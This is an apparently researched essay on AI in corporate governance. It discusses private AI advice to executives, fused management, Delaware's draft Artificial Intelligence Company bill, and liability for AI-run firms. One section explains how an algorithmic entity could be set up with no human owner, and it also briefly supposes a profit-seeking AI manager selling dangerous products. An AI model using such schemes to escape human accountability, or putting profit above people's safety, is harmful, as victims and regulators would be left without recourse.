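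Asking for help suggests that an executive isn't very able, which makes dismissal more likely. Shareholders therefore choose a board that is somewhat friendly to executives, to encourage them to ask anyway. Such a board will sometimes keep an executive even when a better one is available.

Ferreira and Li then add AI that the executive can consult privately and at almost no cost. It has two abilities:

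- **As a tool**, it raises the hardest problem the executive can solve from z to αz, where α is at least 1.
- **As a coworker**, it solves problems up to difficulty √κ by itself. Here κ is the chance that it can solve a problem the executive can't. If κ is 0.25, AI can solve half of all problems but only a quarter of those that defeat the executive, because these tend to be harder.

A capable AI coworker lets the executive get help without revealing weakness to the board. To keep the executive talking to directors, shareholders have to make the board even friendlier. This makes dismissal less likely, so shareholders can also pay the executive less. The executive ends up no better off, and the company loses value because it keeps weaker leaders. Using AI as a tool also leads to lower pay and less monitoring, but it creates value on balance because it makes executives more productive. The combined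 effect of executives' use of AI could therefore be to create or destroy value.

Directors can use AI too, which reduces these effects. It reverses them only if AI improves directors' skills considerably more than executives'.

These results are theoretical and depend on the advice being private. If directors could read everything the executive asked the AI, asking the AI would reveal as much as asking the directors. Ferreira and Li also assume that AI can't replace the chief executive, so they don't test fused management. But their model suggests that companies could adopt it for a bad reason. If AI has already led boards to monitor less, abolishing them will look like a small change, even if agency costs are still high.

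*AI and Corporate Governance*, an INSEAD working paper, is more optimistic about boards. It argues that AI could finally let directors do the job they are supposed to do, by narrowing the gap between what they know and what managers know, and by helping them follow the company between meetings. The advisory firm Cutter similarly says that with an AI interface to all the company's data, directors could in theory see as much as managers do, though it adds that boards might not want unrestricted access, for legal reasons.

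The lack of time limits, which Petrin treats as a reason to merge the two tiers, can also be a reason to keep them. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether boards or executives make better use of AI, and executives seem to be ahead. A survey cited by Ferreira and Li found that AI use among top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives used it more often than other executives. Most boards still use it for summaries and minutes.

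### Harm to outsiders

An AI manager could serve its owners perfectly and still harm other people. If its only goal is profit, it might sell a dangerous product whenever the expected fines are smaller than the gains. Petrin replies that companies could program their software to obey all applicable laws. That would help most where the law sets a clear limit, such as a maximum level of pollution, and less where it requires reasonable care, which takes judgment.

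Armour and Eidenmüller expect attention to shift from costs inside the company to this kind of harm once AI replaces human directors. They think this will happen first in "self-driving subsidiaries", parent-owned companies that perform one limited function without human directors. The parent's investors could still complain to its board about the decision to set up such a subsidiary. But outsiders harmed by the subsidiary would find no person inside it to hold responsible, which could attract companies that want to avoid liability.

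Owners deciding whether to keep a board have little reason to count this harm. In the middle row of the table, the board costs them 1.5 million more than it saves, so they would vote to abolish it. But if the board also prevented 3 million of harm to people outside the company, owners and outsiders combined would be 1.5 million better off with it. Lawmakers could therefore have good reason to require a separate board even after shareholders no longer want one.

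## Companies with no human leaders, and who answers for them

A company with fused management has no human directors or managers, but it still has owners, who choose the system and can replace it. It differs from an algorithmic entity, which an algorithm runs with no continuing human input or ownership. A company can also have AI managers and a human board. These differences determine which people a court can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

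| Type of company | Owners | Board | Managers | People in the company a court might hold liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI managers, human board | Yes | People | AI | Directors, and in rare cases owners |
| Fused management | Yes | One AI system does both jobs | One AI system does both jobs | Owners, in rare cases |
| Algorithmic entity | None | None | AI | Nobody |

Putting AI managers under a human board would require the least change to the law. The directors would supervise the software as they now supervise a chief executive, and shareholders could sue them if they ignored warning signs. AI can already do some of the management work. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, decides what to stock and hires staff. It opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail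 business AI can manage on its own.

### How a company could lose its last human

In his 2024 article, Petrin outlines how someone could create an algorithmic entity under existing Delaware law. The simplest route uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose rules are in an operating agreement. A person forms an LLC, names an algorithm as its manager in the agreement, and then withdraws. On this reading, Delaware law doesn't require a human member to stay, so the algorithm alone controls the company.

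Another route uses two corporations controlled by the same algorithm. Neither has shareholders, since Delaware doesn't require them. A corporation can also go without a board if it names another legal entity to manage it, so the two corporations name each other. Because neither has directors, the rule that directors must be human doesn't apply.

Petrin takes these steps from *Algorithmic Entities*, a 2018 article by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, and also cites earlier work by Shawn Bayern, another law professor. He writes only that Delaware law "appears amenable" to the idea. His caution is sensible, since Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed Bayern's reading of LLC law in 2018, and Bayern defended it the following year. The plan is weakest when the last member leaves. Delaware normally dissolves an LLC that has no members unless somebody takes over within 90 days or another period set by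 the agreement. This grace period gives a dead owner's representatives time to step in, for example, but a court might refuse to let a founder use it to keep a company ownerless for good.

Petrin mentions businesses such as cloud storage rental, online gambling and services like Uber or Airbnb. The algorithm could decide how to spend the proceeds. It might give them to charity, but Petrin thinks it is more likely to cause harm. He reports LoPucki's warning that such entities are "inevitable", may already exist and could become a major threat to humanity without swift and drastic regulation. They might be best suited to harassment, political interference, financial crime or terrorism, because the authorities would struggle to find, deter or punish them.

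The deterrence argument is strong. When an ordinary company commits a crime, its managers risk prison and its owners risk their money, but an algorithmic entity has no managers or owners. An honest founder also has little reason to create one, since withdrawing means giving up the profits, so the idea may appeal most to people who want to distance themselves from a crime. But a criminal founder would probably keep some secret control over the algorithm, which gives investigators a person to look for. The entity would also need computing power and a way to receive payments, and the authorities can often cut these off. Petrin himself notes in his 2026 paper that courts already seem able to reach assets controlled by AI.

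### Delaware's "Artificial Intelligence Company"

Delaware is planning a new kind of company that AI would direct but that would still have an owner. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described work on a scheme to test AI agents in corporate governance. That work led to a draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

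An AIC has one member, who owns it, and an AI agent that manages it. It needs no directors, executives or employees. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and can pursue any lawful business except banking. The company dissolves if it loses its owner. If it loses its AI manager, the owner must appoint another within 30 days and run the company in the meantime.

The founder of an AIC therefore can't withdraw and leave the algorithm in charge. Two AICs can't own each other either, because the draft bars one AIC from owning another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can own an AIC, so if an LLC with no members is lawful, it could own one, and there would again be no human behind the company. Officials could catch this during the trial, because they review each application and every applicant must name an individual as its contact.

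An AIC is close to fused management, but its owner has much more control than a typical shareholder, and can retrain the AI, inspect every record and dissolve the company at will. A single owner also doesn't have to get thousands of shareholders to agree on goals. Even a successful trial would therefore be limited evidence about fused management in large listed companies.

Under the draft, the owner also owes the company duties of loyalty and care. But only the owner may sue in the company's name, so while the company is trading, it seems that nobody else could enforce those duties.

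### The trial and its limits

At first, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which companies test something new under supervision. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's attorney general and chief justice or their stand-ins, would decide which companies to admit. It could exempt them from particular state rules if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. Each test could last up to 24 months and the scheme 30 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Officials could suspend a test at any time, and owners would have to show they could switch off the AI.

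Read literally, the draft allows a narrower trial than the publicity suggests. It requires applicants and the parties they deal with to be "entities", a term that excludes individuals. So during the trial, only organisations could own an AIC or do business with one. An AIC couldn't run a shop like Andon Market, which sells to ordinary customers.

*AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, describes another safeguard. Before an AIC starts work, its owner would have to build limits into the AI's code, and the AI would check each planned activity against them. The June draft doesn't require this. It confines each company to a written statement of purpose and requires the AI to record every action. Those records would help people discover a breach but wouldn't prevent one.

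### Whom the liability shield protects

The owner has to give the company enough capital for its business. The company's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which Delaware's Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. In return, the owner isn't liable for the company's debts. The owner loses this protection by using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by allowing business that the owner should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the protection is companies' incentive to take part.

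It is unclear how much the shield protects an AIC's owner. Suppose the minimum capital is 1 million, and an AIC has 3 million in cash and owes 1 million. Its AI then causes 20 million of harm. If the shield holds, all the claimants share the 3 million. But the draft also requires the owner to top up the company's capital whenever it falls below the minimum, and lets creditors enforce this. The company now owes 21 million, so its assets would have to exceed 22 million, and the owner would have to add 19 million. Under another provision, though, owners aren't liable for the company's debts merely because they own it. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and in this example that decision would determine almost all of what the owner owes.

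### The arguments for and against the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, make the supporters' case. They argue that bans on AI-run business are unlikely to work, and that without a legal form for AI the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Giving an AI a legal form, they say, makes its conduct traceable and gives claimants an entity to bring claims against.

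John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in the project. Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. Spotlight Delaware reports that she told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to state revenues. Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.

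Critics quoted by Fasken call the AIC a "solution in search of a problem", because AI can work inside companies that have people in charge. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed excessively generous and poorly justified. In October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan, including its safety assessments. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Quinn is also concerned that the draft would exempt many of the scheme's records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

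The critics are right that most victims of AI don't need someone new to sue, because they can already sue the company that used the AI and harmed them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's case is stronger for AI agents that nobody admits to operating, but the people behind those agents are unlikely to apply for a supervised trial.

The trial would be more useful as a source of evidence, because officials could inspect the records of AI-run companies and the committee would have to publish a final report. The draft is also stricter than ordinary company law in some respects, such as its requirements to keep records and to warn anyone dealing with an AIC.

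The draft presumes that an AI and its company know every fact the AI holds or can derive, and that the AI intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. This provision could be useful well beyond the trial, because many legal claims require proof of knowledge or intent, and a company with no human leaders may have nobody whose mind a court can examine.

### Petrin's three outcomes for managers' liability

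Once AI replaces directors and managers, shareholders can no longer sue them for breach of duty. In 2024 Petrin described three possible consequences.

Lawmakers might abolish managers' liability, since no human managers would be left to sue. Petrin finds this plausible because such claims are already rare and hard to win in many countries. But the threat of a claim can influence behaviour even if few claims succeed. An AI system has no money of its own to lose, so any deterrent would have to target the people who choose, configure or sell it.

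Alternatively, shareholders might sue the AI. For that to be worthwhile, the AI would need a legal identity and money of its own. Petrin suggests it could operate through an ordinary company that sells management services, provided someone made sure the company had enough capital. A claim would then resemble one against an outside contractor, and how much shareholders could recover would depend on the company's funds.

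The remaining possibility is to sue those who design, program or sell the system, as in product liability cases. A court would ask whether the system was deficient or fell short of standards set in advance. This would put pressure on the people best able to fix faults, and most suppliers would have more money than a purpose-built AI company.

Proving a deficiency would be difficult, though. If an AI buys a rival and the deal loses money, the system may have been faulty or the company may just have been unlucky. Courts generally avoid second-guessing honest, informed business decisions by directors, and they would need a similar rule for software. Otherwise suppliers would in effect insure their customers against business risk, and charge for it. A standard based on testing would be more workable. Courts could consider, for example, whether the supplier had checked the system for cheating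 before selling it.

Petrin also mentions, in a footnote, the option of making shareholders liable. This would give them a strong reason to choose a safe system, but he notes considerable resistance to the idea. Limited liability lets people buy shares in a company without risking everything they own.

### Why Petrin favours liability for the company itself

In 2026 Petrin wrote about people outside the company who are harmed by AI. He found that courts can generally handle these cases under existing law, because they usually consider what an organisation did rather than whether the AI itself was at fault. For example, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a customer incorrect information.

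But fused management would expose a weakness in this approach. In Canada and the United Kingdom, a company is usually liable only if a court can attribute a human wrong to it. If AI makes the decisions and nobody could have foreseen the harm, there may be no human wrong to attribute, and the claim fails. Some American courts partly avoid this problem by adding together what several employees did or knew. That wouldn't help much in a company with no human leaders and few employees.

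Petrin wants companies to have their own duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake. A court would compare the whole enterprise's conduct with an objective standard of care. He opposes making companies automatically liable for every harm their AI causes, because the risks vary too much between uses, but he accepts that automatic liability may suit some narrow applications.

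This fits fused management well because the owners bear the loss when the company pays, so they have a reason to choose a safer system. It works less well for a company with little capital, and worst for an algorithmic entity, which has no owner to bear the loss, so victims could recover only what the entity holds unless they had a claim against its makers.

Petrin advises against making AI a legal person. Supporters of AI personhood argue that victims could then sue the AI directly. He replies that lawmakers would have to define an AI's rights, its standard of care and its state of mind, and work out how to punish it. Personhood could also shield the people and companies behind the AI, and it is unclear how it would help victims get money, since courts can already reach assets controlled by AI. If the law leaves a gap, he would rather treat the AI as the company's agent, much like an employee,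 but he expects such gaps to be rare.

Under Delaware's bill, the company is the legal person and the AI is its manager, so the bill doesn't make AI a legal person in this sense. Petrin's worry about shielding the people behind the AI still applies, because that protection is the bill's main attraction for owners.

### Human judgment and the manager as steward

For companies that still have directors, Petrin relies on *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Federal Court of Australia decision in a case brought by the country's corporate regulator. He thinks it may be the first decision to comment directly on directors' use of AI. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using AI to get through their board papers, and suggested it could help with information overload. But it said that technology, though it may help directors understand, "cannot displace judgment". It urged caution about reading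 AI summaries instead of the papers, and told boards to adopt formal policies rather than tolerate informal use.

Petrin describes the court's remarks on delegating decisions to AI as dicta, comments that weren't needed to decide the case and so don't bind later courts. The remarks still suggest how a court might treat a board that approves whatever its software recommends. Such a board would be a fused board in practice, and its human members could breach their duties even if the software's decisions were excellent.

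*Mobley v. Workday*, an American case that Petrin discusses, suggests a more permissive approach. Employers had delegated hiring decisions to Workday's software, and the court was concerned with the allegedly discriminatory results, not the delegation itself. Petrin cautions that the ruling rests on anti-discrimination law and may not apply outside it.

Petrin doesn't expect the demand for human judgment to last indefinitely, since keeping a human "decider" may eventually be unwise. Managers would then become stewards, who make sure the company has suitable systems, processes and controls. Courts would judge them mainly on that work and much less on individual decisions. A steward might be liable for installing an untested system, for example, but not for a bad acquisition that a well-tested system chose.

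This is a sensible rule while people and AI lead companies together. It also avoids making directors personally responsible for decisions they can't improve. But it requires managers to act as stewards, and complete fused management would remove them. Delaware's draft in effect gives the steward's job to the single owner. In a listed company, the job would fall to thousands of shareholders, and a court could hardly hold each of them liable for doing it badly.
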